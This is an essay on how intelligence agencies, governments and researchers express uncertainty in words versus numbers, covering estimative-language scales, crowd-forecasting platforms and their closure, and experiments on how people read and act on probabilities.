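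Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to define the words. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support, so they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts couldn't estimate, and they ruled out strengthening it with "serious" or "distinct".

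Some colleagues laughed at Kent's scale. Others, whom he called the "poets", objected that it gave language a bogus precision and that a writer on such matters could convey only a general idea. They also liked phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds the evidence can't justify. Rank was another obstacle, because nobody would tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just written was against the rules. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and a note in a later edition of the essay records that his efforts "did not prevail".

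The poets were partly wrong about the words, since analysts largely agreed on what some of them meant. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For "probably", 90% of the analysts gave a figure within ten points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only about half came within ten points of the most popular answer, and most of the replies were spread between 25% and 95%. In a later study, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer made famous in a 1999 book, 23 NATO officers put percentages on such phrases. They agreed fairly well on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the rest.

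### The weatherman's example

The US military's Defense Intelligence Agency switched to numbers for a while. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to two generals who thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, intelligence analysts could too. In January 1976 the agency began adding percentages to the judgements in some reports, along with a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources.

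The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. That July the agency extended the percentages to every major judgement in one series of reports. It kept using them until at least August 1977, and probably for two more years.

Marchio found no definitive reason why the practice ended, but the officials who had pushed for it left in 1977. Some analysts had also warned that a percentage made a hunch look more exact than it was, and the agency hadn't consistently checked how accurate its judgements were. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 CIA study mentioned the experiment as one to copy. Readers seem to have coped well with the numbers, but they didn't want them enough to insist on them after those officials left.

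### Official meanings for the words

Intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, which revived the argument over whether estimates should use words or numbers. American intelligence launched an internal prediction market in 2010, and a year later the National Research Council urged analysts to give numerical probabilities whenever they could. According to Marchio, a draft of the new rules for analysts included numbers as an option. The final version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, asks for words and defines each by a range of percentages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published it as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar "probability yardstick".

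| Kent's scale | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% |
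| | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% or more |

An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in US intelligence estimates and a "realistic possibility" in British ones. The British scale has gaps between its probability ranges, and a chance of exactly 50% falls into one of them.

The British guidance explains that analysts use words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and numbers could make them seem too precise. But the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* uses the yardstick to score the chance of a terrorist or cyber attack, then converts the result to a percentage so that it can be compared on the same chart with risks such as accidents and natural hazards.

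### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of the meetings in which his advisers estimated the chance that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team that had tracked bin Laden put it at 95%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence said 60%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama found the numbers confusing, complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and treated the matter as an even bet.

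Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama should have arrived at a figure higher than 50%. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of red, the average of the two. In the same way, a president who finds estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally credible should act as if the chance were 69%. More credible estimates should get more weight. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" instructed to doubt the evidence, so it deserved less. In a radio interview carried by the Florida station WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by settling on 50-50, Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

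Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a president should count the disaster of a failed raid when he weighs the outcomes. If he also deliberately lowers the probability because of it, he counts the disaster twice.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two clues are independent, the combined chance is about 84%. Friedman and Zeckhauser thought the advisers on Abbottabad had probably all seen the main evidence, so averaging their estimates was reasonable.

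Obama also needed to know whether it was worth waiting. If there was a 70% chance that bin Laden was in the compound and the agencies had no way to learn more, delay would only give bin Laden time to notice the surveillance. But if another month of surveillance had a 35% chance of proving he was there, a 15% chance of proving he wasn't, and a 50% chance of settling nothing, waiting might be the better choice, even though the current estimate would still be 70%. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report separately how much an estimate could change with new information, which they call its "responsiveness", instead of giving a wide range and leaving the president to guess what it means.

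John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama ever concluded the odds were 50%. Kay, an economist, thinks Obama meant that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. The gap between 50% and 69% may not have mattered much anyway, because Obama ordered the raid, and if a 50% chance was enough to justify it, a 69% chance would have been too.

### Precision, blame and judgement

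The most common argument for using words is that numbers imply false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether such distinctions carry any information in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence tournament, and rounded each to the midpoint of the probability band it fell in. The table shows how much this rounding worsened the Brier scores on average.

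| Forecasts rounded into | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven official US bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we judge" that something is or isn't so | 31% | 562% |

The losses for superforecasters look so large partly because their scores were close to zero before rounding. A 1% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounded to 7%, it scores about 0.005, roughly fifty times worse but still excellent. Rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates to the official American scale loses very little accuracy, so the results are more favorable to carefully defined words than Friedman and colleagues' general conclusion suggests.

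However, the test assumes that readers know the bands and take the midpoint, which the State Department did not do in 1951. Its forecasts were also made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so it can't show whether fine distinctions are meaningful for events decades away. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs an early-warning project on mass atrocities, that the gains from using numbers were especially large for very rare events.

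Fear of blame is a less respectable reason to use words instead of numbers, and people seldom admit to it. Kent thought analysts used phrases like "serious possibility" because they wanted to say something definite without being responsible for it. Eminent experts have a similar motive. Tetlock said at the Harvard Kennedy School session that they can at best tie, and that "more often, they risk losing status if they are wrong". People already assume that a famous expert forecasts better than a stranger, so she gains little from a good score and loses status from a bad one. An unknown forecaster has much more to gain. Intelligence agencies are in the famous expert's position because they have secret sources and people expect them to know more than outsiders.

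Vague words don't always protect the adviser, however. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but in writing they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. The invasion failed, and according to Friedman and colleagues he resented that his advisers hadn't expressed their doubts more clearly. Replacing the number with a vague phrase in a signed paper would fit the explanation that advisers have incentives to be vague. But the general who wrote the report said he had thought readers would take "fair" to mean "not too good", so he may have just misjudged them.

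In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that avoiding clear assessments of uncertainty undermines high-stakes decisions. The book answers the usual objections to numerical estimates, partly with experiments on military officers. One objection is that numbers expose analysts to blame, but Friedman reviews past intelligence failures and concludes that critics fault analysts for ignoring uncertainty as often as for being too specific. This is mildly reassuring for an agency, but it may not reassure an individual analyst who gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened.

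Heard (2019), a CIA analyst writing under a pen name, accepts much of this in a review of *War and Chance* but finds the book naive about how governments decide. Officials must weigh rival interests, earlier commitments and domestic politics, so a good probability helps them but does not settle the decision. They also tend to compare the available options and seldom reconsider how likely the whole policy is to succeed. In another example from Yugoslavia, American analysts warned plainly in 1990 that the country would break up, and policymakers ignored them. A percentage probably would not have changed that. *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study of the 1990 estimate, concludes that analysts must engage with policymakers and understand their priorities if a warning is to lead to action.

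### "Plausible" and "low" in reports on AI

When a panel of experts calls an AI scenario "plausible", its members may have different probabilities in mind, as the members of Kent's board did. They could find out in a few minutes by each writing down a probability before they agree on the word. If they can't put odds on a scenario, they could apply Kent's rule for "possible" to "plausible" as well, using the word without an adjective and telling readers that it carries no estimate.

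Companies that rate the risk from their models as "low" would gain less from borrowing an official scale. The scales work best for questions such as whether a war will start this year, where the probability could be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. Much of the important disagreement about catastrophes is over probabilities below 5%, which the British yardstick covers with a single term. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly complain that calling the chance of terrorists seizing a Pakistani nuclear weapon "remote" doesn't give officials even its order of magnitude.

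Further up the scale, the words can sound too reassuring. Kent noticed that when an analyst calls an important event with a 30% chance "improbable", readers dismiss it more readily than the analyst intends. Under the American directive, an analyst would call human extinction "very unlikely" if it had a 10% chance of happening.

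## Government trials of crowd forecasting

Thousands of American and British officials have given numerical forecasts on platforms that their governments set up. The American forecasts were more accurate than those in ordinary intelligence reports, but analysts almost never cited them. Both governments have since closed their platforms. Officials who knew the American platform mostly blamed the way agencies work and a lack of demand from above, and hardly any blamed the software.

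### An accurate market that few reports cited

In July 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, unveiled the US government's first attempt at crowd forecasting, a market in which people could invest in forecasts of political events. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*, the public and Congress objected to "betting on death", and the market closed a day later.

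US intelligence tried again in 2010 with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network and had people trade with points instead of money. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts over its lifetime. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that these forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. The comparison can't be exact, because most reports express probabilities in words, which someone has to convert into numbers before scoring them. Yet one official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market, or at most about two a year.

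The tournament that produced the superforecasters had even less effect on reports. Its winner, the Good Judgment Project, beat the classified market by 25–30%, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). The agencies passed its training material on to analysts, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the forecasts in a finished report.

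The US intelligence community scored thousands of forecasts and found them accurate, but still did not adopt them. Evidently, institutions don't ignore forecasts only because the numbers lack good grounds, and a good record isn't enough to get forecasts adopted, especially if the people who might use them have never heard of it.

The market also lacked an owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took charge of it for a while and then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service fell outside the agency's job of developing new methods. Funding ran out in 2020. Ciocca and colleagues call this an example of the "valley of death", defence officials' name for the gap between a working prototype and something an agency will pay to keep.

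### What officials blamed

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. Half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers took five possible obstacles from earlier scholarship and counted how many interviewees' answers fitted each.

| Obstacle | Share | People | What it covers |
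|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | 14 | Decision makers don't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | 12 | Analysts and readers don't know the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 | Busy analysts have no time for a new platform |
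| Opacity | 8% | 2 | People distrust a method they can't follow |

The first obstacle combines risk to analysts with simple neglect. An interviewee speculated that middle managers feared numbers because they "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another pointed out that a crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. On neglect, one official said, "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." An agency could therefore lose its forecasts even if nobody there feared them.

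Officials who cited lack of interest mostly thought the platforms covered the wrong questions. One said the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, the difference matters only when the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. The designers could have found out which questions mattered by asking officials how likely an event would have to be before they acted.

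Doubts about accuracy came mostly from not knowing the results. An analyst who never used the market said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed that the forecasters were bored people without real jobs. Very few interviewees suggested that officials would misread a percentage. One did say that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, and neither the market nor the tournament routinely supplied that reasoning.

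Samotin and colleagues list three limits to the study. The interviewees probably don't represent intelligence staff as a whole, because the researchers found them through forecasting projects, academic contacts and the recommendations of other interviewees. Starting from five set obstacles could have hidden a sixth. And the interviews record what people believe went wrong, which may differ from what did. Samotin and colleagues doubt that the sample biased the answers about causes, but it could easily have done so. People who like a tool are more likely to blame the bureaucracy for its failure than the tool, and the study includes few of the analysts who simply ignored it. (All three authors had also published research with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project.)

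The counting was also loose. An answer counted towards an obstacle if any of the three authors thought it was related. The main question asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, so many people suggested a remedy, and the researchers inferred the obstacle from it. They took the common reply that forecasting needs a senior "champion" as a sign of lack of interest, though it fits bureaucratic politics just as well. The order of the top three obstacles therefore means little, since the first was counted for only three more people than the third. The gap between those three and the bottom two is much too large to be explained by loose counting.

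Ciocca and colleagues report that most of the officials they interviewed preferred percentages to words, and that one wanted them rounded to the nearest five. The two papers seem to share interviews, because both report 25 interviews and quote nearly the same remark about allied countries, so neither independently confirms the other. Together they suggest that an official can prefer percentages and still never ask for them, because the people who prepare briefings don't supply them and nothing goes wrong when they are missing.

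Many interviewees thought analysts would have a reason to include crowd forecasts if a senior official demanded to see them or if they appeared in the president's daily brief. The Defense Intelligence Agency's experience in the 1970s suggests that such support can be fragile, since the agency stopped using percentages soon after the officials who had pushed for them left. A rule might last longer, and 60% of the 25 interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

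### Cosmic Bazaar and the second American platform

Britain launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The questions included whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date and how far Covid rates would fall. Only about 200 forecasters took part regularly each month. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, later put the total at 2,000 forecasters and announced that both programmes would ask the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet.

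The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for British analysts, owned and ran Cosmic Bazaar, whereas the American market had no such owner. In 2022 Ciocca and colleagues cited Cosmic Bazaar as proof that crowd forecasting could become established in government. As late as August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions".

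Cosmic Bazaar has since closed, according to an interview with Adam Siegel in Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. Siegel's company, Cultivate Labs, builds forecasting platforms for governments. The work may restart through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists a grant to the institute for a new forecasting programme, meant to embed the methods in NATO governments and add AI forecasters. Cosmic Bazaar closed even though it had an owner, and no public account explains why, so it's unclear what else it needed.

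INFER grew out of a project at Georgetown University and moved to the University of Maryland, with the National Intelligence Council's support. In 2024 the research organisation RAND took it over and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025 RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecaster on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since closed, and RAND keeps the site as a read-only archive of forecasts by several thousand people.

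Proposals to try again keep appearing. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urges US intelligence to resume its work on crowd forecasting and to pay attention this time to incentives within and among agencies. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasting to the structured techniques analysts already use. Both proposals respond to the obstacles that officials named and do not depend on more accurate forecasts.

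### Percentages that never reach the minister

Even when an official puts a probability in a paper, a colleague may take it out. Papers for a minister go through clearance, in which senior officials and the minister's private office approve them. In the essay *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, writes that a paper with a raw percentage in it will probably come back marked as too technical. The director used to work at the Treasury, where some ministers "couldn't read a graph properly".

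If this is common, a lack of numbers in ministers' papers doesn't show that the ministers rejected them. A private secretary who expects a number to confuse the minister has reason to cut it, and the minister never gets the chance to ask for another. This is the version of the first explanation in which staff merely believe that readers can't cope, though the director thinks they are right about some ministers. Misreading hardly came up in the American interviews, perhaps because most of the interviewees were national security professionals, who deal with estimates far more often than a typical minister does.

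The account comes from one former official, who estimates what would happen to such a paper but does not say how many papers were sent back. The director also runs an organisation that sells forecasting workshops and advice, and the essay argues that funders should spend less on platforms and more on that kind of help. The account is still a first-hand description of a step that outsiders seldom see.

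The director's other main complaint is that forecasters refine the wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools told the director that their users wanted help finding the right question more than they wanted a probability. This would make the new, cheap AI forecasts less useful to governments than they sound, unless the systems can also suggest what to ask.

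A probability is most useful to the director when it exposes a disagreement that a word would hide, as the phrase "serious possibility" hid one on Sherman Kent's board. Once two officials see how far apart their numbers are, they can find out what one of them knows that the other doesn't. This could improve the final paper even if it contains no percentages. Samotin and colleagues judged the trial by counting citations, which would miss this benefit.

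### When ministries chose the questions

A Czech trial tested whether officials use forecasts more when they help set the questions. In *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*, the Prague think tank Czech Priorities describes a tournament it ran with the forecasting website Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Sixteen public institutions and ministerial departments each picked topics and attended a workshop to turn them into questions. An average of 72 people forecast each of the 54 questions, and the institutions received 16 reports with the probabilities and the reasoning behind them.

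A handful of the institutions acted on the results. One case concerned debt relief, which the government was redesigning under heavy lobbying. About 6% of the population had debts in arrears at the time. In another case, the Slovak finance ministry had asked for the probabilities of extreme outcomes for Europe's economy so that it could check its own judgements. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in longer policy work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of this. The organisers don't describe what officials would have done without the forecasts, even in the successful cases.

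The organisers easily found interested officials, but only about a quarter of promising contacts saw the process through to the end. Some topics couldn't be turned into workable questions because the data didn't exist or the answer was too far in the future. Officials also didn't want probabilities in just one chapter of a long policy document, because that chapter would look inconsistent with the rest. The organisers therefore recommend choosing issues that get their own paper, and sending three to ten pages of explanation with each handful of forecasts.

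The trial also showed a conflict between making forecasts relevant and making them well grounded. Left to themselves, the institutions would have made almost every question long-term. Long-term forecasts can influence a ten-year strategy, but nobody can score them for years, so neither the forecasters nor the ministry can learn whether to trust them. Short-term questions build a track record quickly but may not bear on any decision the ministry has to make.

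One way around this is to break a distant question into signs that can be observed sooner. Ingber describes how the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, holds workshops with government bodies on questions such as the future of NATO's eastern flank. Participants name indicators of where events are heading, and the foundation puts those on its forecasting site. Glimt, a Swedish site, takes questions directly from Ukrainian officials and asks the public to answer them. Siegel told Ingber that the answers feed into some of Ukraine's analysis of open sources. Most platforms can't claim that much, but Siegel sells such platforms, and his account doesn't show that the forecasts changed a decision.

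### Has $100 million changed any decision?

Much of the money for forecasting research has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. In April 2026 one of the movement's own forecasters, under the username mabramov, posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The post puts the total at nearly $100 million and claims that there is very little to show for it. It compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans look for problems it might solve. Donors to other causes can point to hens freed from cages or children who didn't die of malaria. The author had spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and so had some reason to want forecasting to look important.

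The $100 million is a rough total from donors' published spreadsheets. The Swift Centre's director replied that the essay was wrong to credit the centre with millions in grants, since it earns most of its income from clients. *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, another reply, puts the contribution of the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, at about $50 million over nearly a decade, which could be consistent with $100 million from all donors. According to one commenter, Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund gave $15.9 million in 2025. The fund has since closed, though Coefficient Giving's other funds can still make forecasting grants.

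Defenders answered with examples. The table includes the two from the Czech trial for comparison.

| Who used forecasts | What for | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Czech officials | Redesigning debt relief | The organisers' report |
| Slovak finance ministry | Checking its economic judgements | The organisers' report |
| Coefficient Giving | A grant programme for better AI tests | The programme's announcement cites the forecasts |
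| AI companies | Deciding when stronger models need stronger safeguards | None; details confidential |
| A British minister's team | A central piece of policy | None; details confidential |
| A conference venue | Deciding when to evacuate in a nuclear crisis | The user's own account |
| Economists | Deciding how large an experiment to run | A working paper |

The grant programme is the best-documented case that involves AI. Rosenberg (2026), in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, writes that a tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he heads, helped inspire it. The forecasters had expected AI systems to score near the maximum on most existing tests within a few years, and had indicated that scores on those tests wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Both findings gave a donor a reason to pay for better tests. Funding the programme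 was a modest decision by an organisation that already believed in forecasting, but outsiders can check its connection to the tournament.

Rosenberg also notes that the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers cite the institute's work. Citations show that people read the forecasts, but the Safety Report doesn't link any of the numbers it prints to a decision. His strongest claims concern AI companies and national security officials, and he can't publish the details. The critic offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. Until someone independent has seen them, readers have only the word of people whose salaries depend on whether the work has an impact. Rosenberg acknowledges that the impact has been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

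In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a commenter said they had used prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when people should evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and how many emergency bags to keep there. This applied the cost-loss rule, with a known cost, a known threshold and a person responsible for acting. The critic found it interesting but not a reason to spend $100 million. Another commenter said the market price was probably too low, because bettors couldn't collect their winnings if the world ended.

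Other defenders valued the process of forecasting rather than the numbers. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that would act differently on 63% than on 65%. Almost everyone the grantmaker consulted before funding the London institute's programme saw accurate forecasts as a by-product. They valued choosing questions and bringing disagreements into the open, much as the Swift Centre's director does. If they are right, donors have spent too much on improving accuracy, and a better Brier score is weak evidence that a government's decisions have improved.

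The critic's demand for visible results is reasonable for work on hens and malaria nets, but it is harder for forecasting to meet, because the benefits would be difficult to see even if they were large. If better probabilities improved a $10 billion programme by 1%, the gain would repay the whole $100 million, yet nobody outside the programme could tell. But the same argument could be made for any spending on advice, so it can't justify another $100 million without better evidence.

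A randomised trial could test how forecasts affect decisions. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on forecasts of research results, wrote that she was planning one in her field. Governments could do something similar by giving crowd forecasts to a randomly chosen half of the teams that prepare policy papers and comparing the two groups' recommendations.

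## Experiments on how people respond to probabilities

Most controlled experiments on probabilities test individual readers, not ministries. Participants often misread numerical probabilities, but they misread verbal ones, such as "likely", more, and they usually make better decisions when they have a number. Misreading is therefore a weak reason to keep numbers out of official papers. Researchers have barely begun to test how people respond to probabilities of AI catastrophe, which are smaller and more disputed than the forecasts in most experiments.

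### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, states many of its findings in phrases with official meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases as the panel intends. They showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them slightly reworded, and asked what probability the panel meant. Some people saw only the sentences, some could also look up the official meanings in a table, and the rest saw a range of percentages beside each phrase.

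| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, participants' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The table of official meanings helped only slightly. Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

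The improvement was modest, since more than half of the readers who saw a range below 10% right next to "very unlikely" still put the chance above 10%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, which suggests that the double negatives in some sentences don't explain this result.

Budescu and others later ran a similar test with about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted the phrases as the panel does, and adding numbers raised this to 40%. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations varied more than British readers' and were much further from the official meanings. The international reports on AI also have readers in many languages, and the words "may" and "plausible" in those reports have no official meanings.

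N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the phrases and that none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a phrase usually don't know it, so they don't object. The members of Sherman Kent's intelligence board all approved the phrase "serious possibility" even though they disagreed about what it meant.

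An institution that insists on expressing probabilities in words can still define those words better. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from what people already take phrases such as "likely" to mean. Readers understood these scales better than the ones that the IPCC and the American and British intelligence agencies were using.

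### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and journalists often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All of them then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

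| What people saw | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust, while the verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by one point. Across the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 of a standard deviation and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. A range had close to zero effect on trust in the source. One experiment used migration figures, which are politically contentious in Britain. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

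The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. The site randomly showed visitors one of three versions of an article about unemployment. The versions gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 survey respondents, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain than did those who saw 3.9% alone. They trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

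AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from this research that "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair conclusion about unemployment statistics, but a range around a figure statisticians have already measured is different from the chance of a future event, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. The first experiment also somewhat favored numbers over words, because its verbal warning gave little idea how far off the figure might be. In the second experiment, people thought the figure about equally uncertain whether the range was narrow or four times as wide, so they apparently noticed the range but paid little attention to its size.

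### Deciding whether to salt the road

In three experiments that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Under the cost-loss rule, if salt cost a sixth of the penalty, the manager should salt the roads whenever the chance of ice was above about 17%.

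Participants who saw a numerical estimate of the uncertainty along with the forecast low temperature were better at deciding when salting the roads was worth the money than those who saw only the temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act, but those who also saw the uncertainty estimate were less reluctant. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but participants who got both the advice and the uncertainty estimate did best.

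LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggest that a forecast with a range might keep people's trust because it doesn't look wrong if the weather falls inside the range. Forecasters at Grand Forks published a single river height, so they didn't have this protection.

The road-salting results are good evidence that people without training can use probabilities. But the task was much easier than making policy, because participants knew the price of salt and the size of the penalty, salt always worked, and they made the same kind of choice repeatedly.

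### Numbers in front of officials

Some intelligence experts argue that a percentage looks more scientific than it is and might lead officials to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and 3,017 members of the public. In one scenario, analysts have traced three American hostages to a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, that if they were, special forces could "very likely" rescue them, and that the mission was "unlikely" to harm civilians. Others read that the chances were 65%, 80% and 35%, respectively.

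The 199 officials who considered only this version of the raid supported it less when they saw numbers instead of words (an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.3) and were more supportive of waiting for more information (4.1, compared with 3.1). Among the other 208 officials, who also considered a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces, numbers had no clear effect on overall support for action. Members of the public were, on average, about half a point less willing to act when they saw numbers.

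The fear that numbers make officials reckless therefore looks mistaken, at least for decisions like these. It is harder to tell whether numbers improved the officials' judgment. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people considered the risks more carefully or were biased against acting on numbers. The version in words may also have described a more attractive raid than the version in numbers. In a review that they cite, the typical reading of "unlikely" is 16% and of "very likely" is 85%. Participants who read the words that way would have thought the danger to civilians was much lower than the 35% given in the numerical version.

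People can multiply numerical probabilities together, but not phrases like "likely" and "very likely". If there is a 65% chance that hostages are in a compound and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, a rescue mission has a 52% chance of success.

### Giving a number and receiving one

The same researchers also asked participants to estimate probabilities themselves, and this time using numbers made the estimates less accurate. The 208 officials answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Officials who used percentages had Brier scores about 14% worse than those who used phrases. They were also more overconfident, with estimates averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases.

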